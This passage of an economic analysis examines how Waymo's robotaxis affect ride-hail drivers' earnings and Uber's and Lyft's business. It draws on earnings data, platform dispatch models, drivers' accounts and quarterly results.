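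The same subtraction for Denver gives an apparent effect of about six points, even though the service there had not yet opened. This is more than twice the difference Gridwise found for trips per hour in the five robotaxi cities. Denver was the most extreme of the 15 large metropolitan areas in Solo's comparison, and an average over five cities should vary less than the figure for one, but gaps of a few points are evidently common.

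However, Solo's figures don't rule out an effect from Waymo. They combine passenger and delivery work, so a change in food delivery could explain much of what happened in Denver. And Waymo was probably too small in Atlanta in 2025 to have changed the city's average much. The two apps also disagree on the national trend. Solo found that hourly earnings fell 2% in 2025, while Gridwise found that they had risen about 2% by the end of the year. This gap is larger than the local difference to be explained using Gridwise's data.

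Risher claims that rides with Lyft drivers in San Francisco grew by almost 10% in 2025. That could be true even if each driver was getting fewer rides per hour, because the claim is about total rides, not what each driver earns. If rides grew by 10% and trips per hour fell by 5%, for example, drivers' total hours would have grown by about 16%.

### Other reasons for pay to change

More drivers competing for trips could lower trips per hour even without robotaxis. This has probably happened across the country, since trips per hour fell nationwide even though Waymo operated in only a few cities. The Rideshare Guy suggests that the platforms have also cut incentives because they have plenty of drivers and less need to attract more. If driver numbers grew faster in the robotaxi cities than elsewhere, the effect of the extra drivers would look like an effect of robotaxis in Gridwise's comparison.

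Los Angeles may be an example. USC Schaeffer found that people in the city's entertainment industry reported financial strain in early 2026. Some of them may have started driving for Uber or Lyft, and others may have taken fewer rides. Either would reduce drivers' trips per hour, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

The platforms' pay algorithms are another possible cause. Uber and Lyft can change what they offer drivers for a trip at any time, and can do so differently in each city. In Austin, pay per trip fell by 5.3% in the year to July 2025 while drivers became slightly busier, which looks more like a change in pay policy than a loss of passengers. Some Austin drivers reported much larger losses to The Rideshare Guy.

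The mix of trips also affects average pay. Gridwise found that premium rides grew from 14.0% to 20.1% of Uber's trips and from 6.1% to 8.8% of Lyft's between the second quarters of 2024 and 2026. Premium rides pay more, so their growing share raises national pay per trip. In a city where they were already common, pay per trip could rise more slowly than the national average even if pay for an ordinary trip rose just as fast.

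In January 2026, a California law, SB 371, also reduced the cover that Uber must carry against uninsured drivers from $1 million to $60,000 per person and $300,000 per crash. If Gridwise counts insurance as part of the platform fee, cheaper cover could lower the fee rate. But the law applies throughout the state, and the rate fell by 46% in San Francisco and only 3% in Los Angeles. It also fell by 29% in Atlanta, where the law doesn't apply. The Rideshare Guy reports that the insurance charge on fares has not shrunk. The law may have contributed a little to the decline in San Francisco's fee rate, but it can't be the main reason. Nor can it explain the falls in pay during 2025, before it took effect.

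### A study that could isolate Waymo's effect

Because Waymo has opened in different cities at different times, researchers could compare how drivers' pay changed after each launch with how it changed over the same period in cities that Waymo has announced but not yet entered. Those cities are a better comparison than the country as a whole because Waymo chose them too, presumably for similar reasons. If pay in the two groups had moved together for a year or more before the launch, a gap that opened soon afterwards would be much stronger evidence that Waymo affected pay.

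Cities that already have Waymo would make poor comparisons. Waymo is still growing in Phoenix, so drivers' pay there may also be falling because of robotaxis. Comparing Denver with Phoenix would therefore understate Waymo's effect in Denver.

Another comparison is between earnings just inside and just outside the service area. The table below uses invented numbers for two cities, only one of which Waymo has entered.

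| Trips per hour | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| City with Waymo, inside its service area | 2.00 | 1.88 | −0.12 |
| City with Waymo, outer suburbs | 1.80 | 1.77 | −0.03 |
| City without Waymo, similar central area | 2.00 | 1.97 | −0.03 |
| City without Waymo, outer suburbs | 1.80 | 1.78 | −0.02 |

In the city with Waymo, the central area lost 0.09 more trips per hour than the suburbs. In the other city, the difference was 0.01. The estimated effect is therefore a loss of 0.08 trips per hour, or 4% of the original rate of two. The calculation removes the effects of citywide changes, such as a weak local economy, and of changes that affect all city centres, such as more people working from home.

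Comparing drivers' pay inside and outside Waymo's service area would understate the loss if some drivers moved out to the suburbs. This problem is worst near the border, where a driver who finds few passengers on one side can cross to the other in minutes. Drivers on both sides would end up waiting about equally long, so a comparison of pay just inside and just outside the border might show no effect even if Waymo had hurt everyone nearby.

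Riders are less mobile than drivers. Few people will walk half a mile to get a Waymo, so researchers should be able to estimate how many passengers Waymo has taken by comparing the number of Uber and Lyft trips that start on each side of the service area's border. They could also look only at trips that start inside the area, which a Waymo can replace only if they end inside it too. If trips to destinations just inside the border fell after a launch and trips to destinations just outside did not, the drop would be hard to attribute to anything but Waymo. Border comparisons are therefore a good way to estimate the displacement ratio, but staggered launches are better for estimating the effect on pay.

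Waymo also expands its existing service areas, as it did in five metropolitan areas in late October 2026. Each expansion brings the service to new neighbourhoods on a known date, so researchers need not rely only on Waymo's few city launches.

No published study of robotaxis seems to use this design yet. The closest model is *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*, which combined a staggered rollout with geographic borders to study Lyft's earnings floor. Its results show how much the choice of comparison group can matter. Earnings per ride rose by an estimated 27% or so in a version with 9,040 drivers and about 13% in one with 1,335. Waymo's effect on pay is probably only a few percent, so a poor comparison group could easily produce an error larger than the effect.

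A study of Waymo would also need records of individual drivers' logged-in time, including drivers who later quit. Following the drivers who were active before a launch would show what happened to their pay, and counting everyone's hours would show how many people left or never started. Uber and Lyft have all of this information, and Gridwise has some of it, at least for drivers who keep using its app.

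## Judging the effect where Waymo cars and drivers share an app

In San Francisco, riders choose between a Waymo and a driver when they decide which app to open. In Austin and Atlanta, riders open Uber either way, and Uber decides which kind of car to offer. Uber therefore has some control over how many trips its drivers in those cities lose, and which ones.

The displacement ratio, d, is probably higher on a shared app than the 0.6 in the running example. Someone who requests an UberX and gets a Waymo had already decided to take an Uber, and without Waymo would nearly always have ridden with a driver. If d is 0.9, the estimated 24,000 weekly Waymo rides in Atlanta replace 21,600 drivers' trips, compared with 14,400 if d is 0.6. The true number could be lower if Waymo's cars shorten waits enough to bring in new riders, or if some people open Uber only because they hope to get a Waymo.

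### Why a platform might favour robotaxis

Suppose a platform owns its robotaxis and a rider pays $16 for a trip. If a driver takes it, the platform pays the driver $12 and keeps $4. If a robotaxi takes it, the platform spends perhaps $3 on electricity and wear and keeps $13. For any single request, then, the platform does better by sending the robotaxi. The price of the robotaxi doesn't affect this choice, because it is a sunk cost, which the platform can't recover by leaving the car parked.

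Over several months the choice is more complicated, because a driver who no longer gets the better trips earns less per hour and may stop working. The platform then also loses the trips that driver would have made in places with no robotaxi nearby.

Uber's position in Austin and Atlanta differs from this example because Waymo owns the cars and bears their sunk cost. Uber presumably has to pay Waymo part of each fare, much as it pays a driver, so its gain from sending a Waymo could be much smaller than $9, or even negative.

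Uber doesn't fully control the cars either. IT之家's *Waymo计划独立进入两地Robotaxi市场，放弃与Uber合作* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, describes Uber's complaints about limits on how it could deploy the cars and Waymo's complaints about Uber's route planning and cleaning. In most models of mixed fleets, where robotaxis and human drivers receive trips from the same app, the platform can send any robotaxi anywhere.

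The arrangement is also temporary. Waymo's contract with Uber ends in May 2028, a few months after Waymo's own app is due in both cities. Once that app launches, Uber will be free to offer other companies' robotaxis there, according to Popa. Uber expects to commit more than $10 billion to robotaxis over the coming years, Yildirim (2026) reports in *‘They've Had Their Fair Share of Issues’*. If Uber spends some of that on its own cars, its incentives will move closer to those in the example.

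### A simulation of New York

In a working paper described in UCLA Anderson Review's *Uber's Conundrum*, Francisco Castro, Jian Gao and Sébastien Martin simulated what might happen as a platform in New York replaced drivers with robotaxis. They used records of 1.1 million trips between 11 a.m. and 1 p.m. on workdays in January 2020, before the pandemic reduced traffic. Their simulator sent the nearest car to each request, and they predicted how drivers would respond as the number of robotaxis grew.

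With 13,000 drivers and no robotaxis, 93% of the people who requested a ride got one, compared with 84% with 9,000 robotaxis and no drivers. The average robotaxi served about 30% more requests than the average driver, but service was worse because there were fewer cars. The same could plausibly happen on a real platform. It can have plenty of drivers because idle ones cost it almost nothing, but it has to buy every robotaxi and has little reason to buy one that would often sit empty.

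Service fell by about 5% in Times Square and by 13% in Stapleton, a neighbourhood on Staten Island, because the platform kept its robotaxis where demand was highest. Average waits rose by about one minute in Times Square and by 20 minutes in some suburbs. The simulation assumes that people cancel after 20 minutes, so the 20-minute figure is hard to take literally and presumably means that hardly anyone in those suburbs could get a car.

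Service can also get worse partway through the shift to robotaxis, if drivers leave faster than robotaxis arrive. In a hypothetical city, riders request 1,000 trips an hour in the centre and 500 in the suburbs. Each trip pays a driver $12, but a central trip takes 20 minutes of the driver's time and a suburban one takes 40, including the empty drive back. At first, 900 drivers share all the trips and earn $20 an hour, the least any of them will accept. They take whatever trips the app offers.

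The platform then buys 333 robotaxis, just enough to serve the centre. This leaves drivers only the suburban trips, which pay at most $18 an hour even with no waiting, so all 900 drivers quit and nobody serves the suburbs. The table compares this with two alternatives, using the same $13 and $4 per trip that the platform kept in the earlier example.

| | Robotaxis in use | Drivers | Requests served per hour | Platform keeps per hour, before buying cars |
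|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before robotaxis | 0 | 900 | 1,500 | $6,000 |
| Robotaxis take all central trips | 333 | 0 | 1,000 | $13,000 |
| Drivers keep 125 central trips | 292 | 375 | 1,500 | $13,875 |
| Robotaxis take every trip | 667 | 0 | 1,500 | $19,500 |

If the platform leaves 125 of the central trips to drivers, 375 drivers can again earn $20 an hour, and they also serve the suburbs. The platform also makes more money than it would by giving robotaxis all the central trips. In reality, some drivers would accept $18 an hour, so the collapse would be less sudden.

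In Castro and his co-authors' simulation, the platform behaves similarly. It favours robotaxis until service drops below a threshold, then gives drivers priority again to slow their departure. Once it has enough robotaxis, it stops using drivers. Drivers therefore get priority only while the platform is short of robotaxis.

Atlanta and Austin are far from the later stages of this process. Waymo had a few hundred cars in each city in September 2026, and only human drivers still offered larger vehicles, premium service and trips outside Waymo's area. The simulation also covers only two midday hours in New York, an unusually dense city, so its percentages are not forecasts for Atlanta or Austin.

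### When a platform should leave drivers the better trips

*The Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on Ride-Hailing Platforms with Strategic Human Drivers* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to study when a platform should give robotaxis first choice of trips. In the model, the platform owns the robotaxis and decides where they go. It also takes a fraction R of the fare as commission on each trip a driver completes. Drivers are strategic, meaning they wait for passengers wherever they can earn the most. Demand is steady in each region of the city, and a rider who finds no car available gives up at once.

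Under the simplest policy, which Gao and his co-authors call "AV-first", the platform uses its robotaxis as profitably as it can, as if it had no drivers, and offers drivers the remaining requests. Their main result is that this policy isn't always the most profitable, even though the platform keeps the whole fare from a robotaxi trip.

One of their examples, with numbers added, shows why. Each hour, 120 riders in the centre and 120 in a suburb want to travel to destinations in the centre. Each trip takes half an hour, and so does the empty drive out to the suburb. The platform has 30 robotaxis and 60 drivers.

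Under AV-first, the robotaxis stay in the centre and serve 60 riders an hour. The drivers compete for the other 60, so each gets one trip an hour and spends half the time waiting. They would do no better by driving to the suburb, because the empty drive would take as long as the wait, so they stay in the centre and nobody serves the suburb.

If the platform leaves the centre to the drivers, they serve all 120 riders there without waiting, and each driver gets two trips an hour instead of one. The robotaxis go to the suburb, where each completes one trip an hour. Together, the drivers and robotaxis serve 150 riders instead of 120.

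Drivers and riders are both better off, but the platform may not be. If it keeps a fraction A of the fare from a robotaxi trip, its hourly income, measured in fares, is

60A + 60R under AV-first, and 30A + 120R if drivers get the centre.

The platform earns more by leaving the centre to drivers only if R is greater than A ÷ 2. In the model, the platform owns the cars, so A is 1 and its commission, R, would have to exceed 50%. Gao and colleagues put Uber's usual commission at 20% to 30%, and Gridwise's median for Atlanta in 2026 was 13%. A platform that owned its cars would therefore choose AV-first in this example, and drivers would get half as many trips.

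The calculation may differ for Uber because it has to pay Waymo. If Uber kept 20% of the fare on a Waymo trip, for example, it would prefer to leave the centre to drivers as long as it kept at least 10% on their trips. Waymo's ownership of the cars could therefore protect drivers for now, but Uber would have more reason to put robotaxis first if it owned a fleet.

More generally, AV-first is the most profitable policy if drivers would serve all the remaining requests, or if the platform has enough robotaxis to serve everyone, in which case drivers get no trips. Drivers have the best chance of keeping good trips when robotaxis are scarce, the commission is high, and some drivers would otherwise wait in a crowded area while riders elsewhere go without a car. Even then, the platform never leaves a robotaxi idle while it gives trips to drivers.

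Drivers can also lose trips that no robotaxi takes. In the model, a platform can sometimes increase its profit by hiding some requests in a crowded area from drivers. Drivers there then wait longer, so some move to places that are short of cars.

Gao and his co-authors proved that a platform using AV-first when it shouldn't loses at most 20% of its profit in a city with two regions, if driving costs nothing and the numbers of drivers and robotaxis are fixed. When they let drivers quit and let the platform choose how many robotaxis to buy, the loss reached 35% in one example. A platform probably has more reason to look after drivers who can leave.

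These results are about the platform's profit, so they show only indirectly what happens to drivers' pay. In *The Impact of Automation on Workers When Workers Are Strategic*, Benjaafar, Wang and Yang (2025) examine pay directly and find that robotaxis can lower or raise it. Robotaxis give the platform a substitute for drivers, which lowers pay. But they also let it steer drivers away from places where too many are waiting, which sometimes leads to higher pay and more drivers. The outcome depends partly on what robotaxis cost and whether the platform gives priority to robotaxis or drivers.

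Researchers who model a shared app have to assume a rule for assigning trips, and their rules differ. In *Ride-Sharing Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (2019), the platform uses every available driver in an area before it sends a robotaxi. The models can't show which rule Uber follows in Austin and Atlanta, so any judgement about the effect on drivers there has to come from evidence about the trips they get.

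### Drivers' accounts from Atlanta, Austin and Nashville

In August 2026 the Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union complained to the city council. Its members had reported lower pay, fewer fares and longer waits since Waymo launched there in June 2025, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026). The union asked for a fee of 50 cents to $1 on each robotaxi ride to help displaced drivers, a ban on robotaxi pickups at the airport, limits on the number of robotaxis, and more public data. Some of these measures would need state action, and Georgia law broadly permits driverless cars.

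The union has no combined figures, though its members share screenshots of their earnings in a WhatsApp group. Its representative, Liza Ramsey, acknowledged that higher fuel, insurance and maintenance costs could also have contributed. Some drivers in FOX 5 Atlanta's *Uber drivers in Atlanta report earnings slashed in half* said their earnings had halved over the past year. They blamed Uber's algorithms as well as robotaxis.

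The Rideshare Guy interviewed several experienced drivers in Austin in 2025 and reports that some had lost 30% to 40% of their income in a year. Almost all of them described Waymo's arrival as the turning point. They said they had allowed for the usual seasonal changes.

Waymo can't have caused losses this large for the average driver in either city. If its 24,000 weekly rides in Atlanta had replaced half of all drivers' trips, drivers there would have only 24,000 trips a week left. By comparison, San Francisco and San Mateo counties have at least 840,000 Uber and Lyft trips a week. In Austin, 100 Waymo cars giving 20 rides a day each would provide 14,000 rides a week. Even if every one of those rides would otherwise have gone to a driver, drivers could have lost 30% to 40% of their trips only if the whole city had no more than about 47,000 ride-hail trips a week. Austin drivers' hourly pay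 fell only 5.3% over about the same period, according to Gridwise's records.

Some drivers may still have lost that much because of Waymo. A driver who works only in central Austin and mostly makes short trips competes with Waymo's cars all day, and a citywide median would hide that driver's loss. But the drivers who have lost the most also have the most reason to join a union or talk to a reporter, so their accounts can't show how common such losses are.

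The union could make its screenshots more useful by collecting them from all its members, including those whose pay went up, and covering several months before and after June 2025. It would also need each driver's hours and usual working area.

Drivers can lose much of their pay without any robotaxis in their city, as one account from Nashville shows. Monique McClain, co-president of the Tennessee Drivers' Union, told the Nashville Scene that her pay for a 60-hour week dropped in late 2024 from about $1,500 to between $600 and $800. That is a fall from about $25 an hour to between $10 and about $13, and it came about a year and a half before Waymo opened in Nashville.

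McClain said that many other drivers had the same experience and that neither Uber nor Lyft gave a clear explanation. The Nashville Scene reports that tourism had attracted too many drivers to the city, though that alone would not usually cut pay in half within two months. Her account shows that when a driver's income falls by half after a robotaxi launch, the cause may be something else. But it is only one person's account, and it doesn't show that Waymo is harmless in Atlanta.

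Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, has said that human drivers on Uber in Austin and Atlanta are "making more money", and that Uber is recruiting fewer drivers in both cities, partly to protect current drivers' earnings. Axios reported no figures for either claim.

Both claims are plausible, since fewer drivers would share the trips and Gridwise found that platform fee rates had fallen in both cities. But recruiting fewer drivers shifts some of the loss to people who would have started driving and now can't. These people are unlikely to appear in records of drivers' earnings or at union rallies.

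In reply to the Atlanta drivers, Uber told FOX 5 Atlanta that it supports a "phased, hybrid transition" that preserves workers' earnings. Uber has also lobbied for rules that would require any robotaxi company to use human drivers as well, according to HRD's *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union*. In New Jersey, it proposed that drivers provide at least 85% of trips during a three-year pilot, according to IT之家. Such rules would suit Uber commercially, because it already has the drivers to comply and Waymo would have to find some.

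Waymo has offered to create a $20 million fund for displaced drivers. Its rides may replace the work of 10,000 drivers nationally, which would make the fund worth $2,000 per driver. Waymo also argues that robotaxis will create jobs supporting the cars. Leah Kaplan, a George Washington University researcher who has studied these jobs, says they include remote monitoring, customer support and fleet maintenance. The Nashville Scene says these jobs will be fewer and more technical, and many may not be in the city where the drivers lost work.

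### Signs to look for

The kind of trips Uber gives to Waymo matters as much as the number. When Waymo launched in Atlanta, it covered 65 square miles, from Downtown to Buckhead and Capitol View, according to RTTNews. If its cars get most of the short trips there, drivers will be left with more of the long ones. Their average pay per trip could then rise while their hourly pay fell, because more of their trips would end far from the next passenger. Pay per logged-in hour, compared before and after the launch for drivers who work mainly inside Waymo's area, is therefore a better measure than pay per trip.

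Airport trips should be examined separately because they tend to be long and well paid. Suppose a driver makes 30 trips a week, five to or from the airport at $27 each and 25 others at $9 each. The total is $360, an average of $12 a trip. If robotaxis take three of the airport trips, the driver loses 10% of the trips but $81, or 22.5% of the pay, before counting anything the driver earns in the freed time.

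Drivers in Atlanta call the airport a reliable source of rides. Nashville's drivers' union described that city's airport as one of the few places where drivers could earn even slightly more than the minimum wage, according to Common Dreams. Allowing robotaxis to pick up at an airport could therefore hurt drivers more than a much larger expansion in a residential district. Waymo already has approval to carry passengers to and from San Francisco's airport, according to a headline in *Rideshare drivers say Waymo is giving rides to unaccompanied kids* (Stone, 2026).

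Waiting times would show whether a city is developing the problem in the New York simulation. If drivers are leaving faster than robotaxis can replace them, waits should lengthen mainly in outlying neighbourhoods and stay about the same in the centre. A citywide average could miss this, since most requests come from the centre. Uber has the records, but anyone could check by noting the wait its app quotes at the same addresses and times each week. Comparing these with waits at similar addresses in a city without robotaxis would help rule out seasonal changes.

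Riders can refuse a Waymo, which gives drivers some protection. But riders can also change a setting to improve their chances of getting one, and people in Atlanta have cancelled on as many as 20 drivers in a row while trying to get one, according to The Rideshare Guy, citing Business Insider. A driver who has already set off when the rider cancels loses time as well as the trip, and a count of completed trips would not include that lost time.

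In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026), Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the present system "a little bit of a crapshoot" for people who want a Waymo. Once those people can use Waymo's own app, Uber's drivers should get fewer cancellations, but they will also lose the trips they now get from these riders when no Waymo is available.

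## Judging what Waymo costs and earns Uber and Lyft

When a rider takes a Waymo instead of an Uber, Uber loses the whole fare in San Francisco but presumably keeps part of it in Austin. Lyft gets nothing in either city. Waymo's effect on each company therefore depends on whether, in a given city, it competes with that company, works with it, or hasn't arrived. The table sorts the 14 cities where Waymo had opened by September 2026.

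| | For Uber | For Lyft |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo only competes | San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Orlando, Nashville, Denver, San Diego, Tampa | The same cities except Nashville, plus Austin and Atlanta |
| Waymo works with the company | Austin, Atlanta | Nashville |
| Waymo has not opened | Everywhere else | Everywhere else |

### How much of their business is exposed

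Uber's gross bookings were $59.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026). Delivery bookings were within $1 billion of ride bookings (Szumski, *Uber Earnings*, 2026), so after allowing for a small freight business, rides accounted for about $29.5 billion.

Uber doesn't publish bookings by city, but its executives said on Uber's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026) that about 60% of ride bookings come from outside the United States and that the 20 largest American cities provide about 30% of the rest. Those 20 cities therefore account for about 12% of Uber's ride bookings, or about $3.5 billion a quarter. This is a rough ceiling on Uber's exposure to Waymo, because the 20 presumably include New York and Chicago, where Waymo had not opened.

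California's fee records imply at least 8.1 million Uber trips a quarter in San Francisco and San Mateo counties, and perhaps another 8 million in Los Angeles County if Uber is at least as large as Lyft there. At $17.50 a trip, close to Uber's average price in San Francisco in January, those trips are worth about $280 million, or 1% of Uber's ride bookings. Lyft's own filings imply 10.8 million trips a quarter in San Francisco and Los Angeles counties. At Lyft's average price of $15.47, they are worth about $170 million, or 3% of the $5.6 billion in gross bookings that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lyft Q3 2026* (2026) reports. These percentages are approximate because the trips are from late 2025 and the bookings are from a year later.

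Uber and Lyft keep most of the exposed bookings. Outside Austin and Atlanta, Waymo was giving about 441,000 rides a week in spring 2026. If 60% of those rides would otherwise have gone to a driver, Uber and Lyft together lost 3.4 million trips a quarter, worth about $60 million at $17.50 each. In the table, Lyft's assumed share of those lost trips is a third, about the same as its share of the two companies' trips in San Francisco.

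| Per quarter | Uber's rides | Lyft |
|---|---|---|
| Gross bookings, third quarter of 2026 | $29.5 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Bookings from the San Francisco and Los Angeles areas, at least | $280 million (1%) | $170 million (3%) |
| Bookings lost to Waymo | $40 million (0.14%) | $20 million (0.36%) |

A displacement ratio of 0.3 would halve the losses, and one of 0.9 would raise them by half. Either way, both companies' losses are too small to notice in results that grow by 17% or more a year, though Lyft loses a larger share of its business than Uber does.

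Uber's finance chief, Balaji Krishnamurthy, told analysts in February that nearly 75% of the company's American profit comes from outside the top 20 cities. If so, a dollar of bookings in the top 20 earns about a fifth less profit than a dollar elsewhere. He also expects robotaxis to take a long time to reach the smaller markets, but Waymo has already opened in San Antonio, Nashville and Tampa.

Uber has more room to grow outside dense cities. On Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Krishnamurthy said fewer than 10% of eligible people in its sparse American markets had used Uber in the past year, compared with more than 50% in dense ones. If Uber grows fastest in the sparse markets, the share of its business exposed to Waymo will shrink, unless Waymo expands faster.

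### Uber's agreement in Austin and Atlanta

Waymo owns the cars and supplies their driving software. Under the arrangement the companies announced in September 2024, Uber took on cleaning, repairs and running the depots, which presumably includes charging. Waymo kept roadside assistance and part of rider support. Uber sets the price, since riders pay the same for a Waymo as for the ordinary ride they requested.

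This division of work has led to disputes. According to IT之家, a group of Waymo's cars got lost in Atlanta in May 2026 because of Uber's route planning. Uber also wrote to Waymo about cars that had illegally passed school buses.

The exclusivity binds both companies until Waymo launches its own app in January 2028. EconoTimes' *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028* reported in November 2026 that Uber plans to keep listing the cars while the agreement lasts, so riders should be able to use either app until May 2028.

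Popa reports that Uber's shares fell by more than 4% on the day it confirmed Waymo's plans, a loss of over $4 billion for a company worth more than $100 billion. But at $17.50 each, the estimated 59,000 weekly Waymo rides in Austin and Atlanta bring in only about $54 million a year in bookings. Investors were presumably worried about future competition, not about losing those rides.

Uber and Waymo have not published how they divide the fare, what Waymo pays for depot work, or whether either guarantees the other a minimum. Whether Uber gains depends on how they split the fare. Suppose Uber keeps $4 when a driver carries a passenger, and 90 of every 100 Waymo rides on its app would otherwise have gone to a driver. Uber gives up $360 on those 90 trips, so it gains only if it keeps an average of more than $3.60 on each of the 100 Waymo rides, not counting depot costs.

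Uber might reasonably accept much less than that. If Waymo instead gave the same 100 rides through its own app, and 60 of those passengers would otherwise have taken an Uber, Uber would lose $240. It would lose the same amount if it kept $1.20 on each Waymo ride booked through Uber, and less if it kept more. Uber could therefore be right to want the partnership even if it makes less profit in Austin and Atlanta than it would have without robotaxis.

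### Lyft's depots in Nashville

In Nashville, Lyft's main role is to look after Waymo's cars. Its staff inspect, charge and clean them and check the tyre pressure, according to *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026). A second depot, which Landymore calls Waymo's largest yet, was due to open in October 2026 with 80,000 square feet and about 70 full-time workers.

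Waymo owns the cars. When Waymo and Lyft announced their partnership in September 2025, they said riders would book through Waymo's app at first and also through Lyft's later in 2026. Waymo therefore sets the fare for rides on its own app, and Lyft has no exclusive right to sell rides in the cars. The companies have not disclosed Lyft's fee for running the depots, its share of any fares on its app, or who would set those fares.

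If Waymo pays Lyft by the car or by the hour, Lyft earns money even from passengers who never open its app. This income would be steadier than a commission, but it wouldn't rise with fares. Waymo could also replace a depot contractor more easily than an app that riders already use to find its cars, because riders wouldn't notice a new contractor.

### Results for the third quarter of 2026

Uber and Lyft both kept growing as Waymo expanded. The figures below are from secwatch.observer and 24/7 Wall St., and the changes shown are from a year earlier. Adjusted EBITDA is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and some other costs.

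| | Uber | Lyft |
|---|---|---|
| Gross bookings | $59.8 billion, up 20% | $5.6 billion, up 17% |
| Trips | 4.1 billion, up 16% | Up |
| Revenue | $14.8 billion, up 10% | $1.82 billion |
| Adjusted EBITDA | $3.0 billion, up 31% | Up 47% |
| Net result | $512 million profit | $9.7 million loss |

Uber's ride bookings alone grew 18%, according to Szumski. Lyft's loss came from $117.9 million in legal, tax and regulatory charges, not from a shortage of riders. Lyft recorded $69.1 million of these charges as a reduction in revenue. Without that reduction, revenue would have been about $1.89 billion, still slightly below the $1.91 billion analysts expected.

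Uber's revenue grew half as fast as its bookings, but this may not reflect pressure from Waymo, since a similar gap in the second quarter had another explanation. Revenue from rides fell that quarter by nearly five percentage points as a share of ride bookings. Krishnamurthy attributed about four of those points to a change in how Uber does business in the United Kingdom. That change mostly affected the accounts. Uber also spent more on cheap services such as motorcycle rides in Brazil.

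Uber's trips grew considerably faster in Los Angeles and San Francisco than in the rest of the country in the second quarter. Krishnamurthy credited Uber's reinvesting its insurance savings in the market, particularly in California. Uber might have kept more of the savings if it had faced less competition there.

Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, made a stronger claim, according to Stocktwits' *Uber CEO Says Waymo Rollout ‘Not Impacting’ Business*. He said that Uber leads in markets such as San Francisco and Los Angeles, and that its share there was higher than six months earlier. Waymo's share could have risen too if Lyft's fell. The comparison also depends on the area covered and on whether the total includes Waymo's rides.

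### Why fees can fall before trips

Uber or Lyft can lose money to Waymo while its own trips and bookings are still growing. Losing a passenger to Waymo costs the company its fee on one trip, but cutting its fee to keep passengers and drivers reduces what it earns on every trip.

Uber may be losing more from lower fees in San Francisco than from trips lost to Waymo in all the cities where they compete. In Gridwise's records, Uber's median platform fee in San Francisco fell from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip over two years. If that drop applied to all of Uber's 8.1 million quarterly trips in San Francisco and San Mateo counties, it would cost Uber about $12 million a quarter. Uber loses an estimated 2.3 million trips a quarter to Waymo across all their shared cities, which would have earned about $7 million in fees at $3.10 each.

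However, Waymo probably explains only part of the fall. Suppose a platform keeps $4 a trip and considers giving up 50 cents to match a competitor. The cut is worth making only if the platform would otherwise lose more than 12.5% of its trips. By the same arithmetic, San Francisco's cut would be worth making only if the platforms expected to lose 47% of their trips without it. They may have feared losing drivers as well as riders, but 47% would be a large loss to expect. Uber and Lyft also compete with each other, so neither can easily keep a high fee if the other lowers its own.

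Earlier in 2026, Lyft's bookings similarly reached a record while promotions reduced its net profit, as Tessier (2026) reported in August in *Lyft bat des records, mais les promotions pèsent sur ses résultats*. Lyft may have aimed the promotions at Uber as much as at Waymo.

### Noh, Tunca and Xu's model

Daehoon Noh, Tunay Tunca and Yi Xu argue in a study forthcoming in *Management Science* that platforms such as Uber have an advantage over robotaxi companies that own their cars. *Why Uber’s Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2026) describes their reasoning. A platform can get more drivers on the road by taking a smaller share of each fare, or fewer by taking a larger one. A robotaxi company has to buy cars to expand, and it can't recover all of that money if demand or prices fall.

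In an invented example of a price war, a robotaxi costs $150 a day to own and support, plus $3 for each of its 20 daily trips. A platform pays its drivers three quarters of the fare.

| | Fare of $16 | Fare of $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi company's result per car per day | $110 profit | $10 loss |
| Platform keeps per trip | $4.00 | $2.50 |
| Driver gets per trip | $12.00 | $7.50 |

At the lower fare, the platform still makes some money on each trip, while the robotaxi company loses money. Lower fares also attract people who would otherwise have travelled another way. Noh and his co-authors find that waits can then lengthen because more riders compete for cars. In the example, some drivers would probably also log out at $7.50 a trip, lengthening waits further. The platform could win them back by keeping less than $2.50, but its profit would fall further.

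Robotaxis can therefore lower both companies' profits and give riders cheaper trips but longer waits. The study concludes that the platform usually has the better business unless robotaxis are much cheaper to run.

Waymo's freeway pause in 2026 illustrates the risk of owning cars. Its weekly rides in California fell by about 13% between April and the July–August average, but it still had to pay for its fleet. Uber had no fleet to pay for when its demand changed. General Motors fared even worse with Cruise, its robotaxi business, which it gave up after heavy spending and trouble with the technology and regulators.

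But sunk costs can also make it harder to push Waymo out of the market. In the example, the company would lose $150 a day by parking a robotaxi but only $10 a day by operating it at a fare of $10, so it should keep the car on the road. Waymo also raised $16 billion in February 2026 and could afford losses for years. If a platform cut its fee to push Waymo out, Waymo might still stay for a long time.

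Evidence from San Francisco gives the model mixed support. Platform fees fell there, but the average prices Obi recorded for Uber and Lyft rose between spring 2025 and January 2026, which doesn't look like a price war. Waymo's off-peak waits also became shorter, although the model is about waits across the whole market. Waymo's profit or loss on each ride would be a better test, but Alphabet doesn't publish it.

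### Whether Waymo needs a partner

Waymo's actions support the opposing view, that it can sell rides directly and doesn't need to share the fare. It took its cars off Uber's app in Phoenix, plans to offer its own app in Austin and Atlanta, and launched in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on its own app. In California, it reached 330,000 rides a week without Uber or Lyft. Riders there installed another app even when Waymo cost more.

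Uber argues that its app keeps robotaxis busier. In February Khosrowshahi said they made 30% more trips a day on Uber than on a single company's app, and in August he said each vehicle on Uber made between the mid-20s and low 30s a day. Waymo's whole fleet averaged about 20 trips per vehicle a day in spring 2026.

Even if Uber is right about the 30% increase in trips, Waymo might not gain from it. A Waymo that makes 20 trips a day at $19.69, its average San Francisco price in January, takes in $394. On Uber it might make 26 trips at Uber's average of $17.47 and take in $454. Waymo would be better off only if Uber kept less than about 13% of the fare, and the cost of electricity and wear for the six extra trips would lower that limit.

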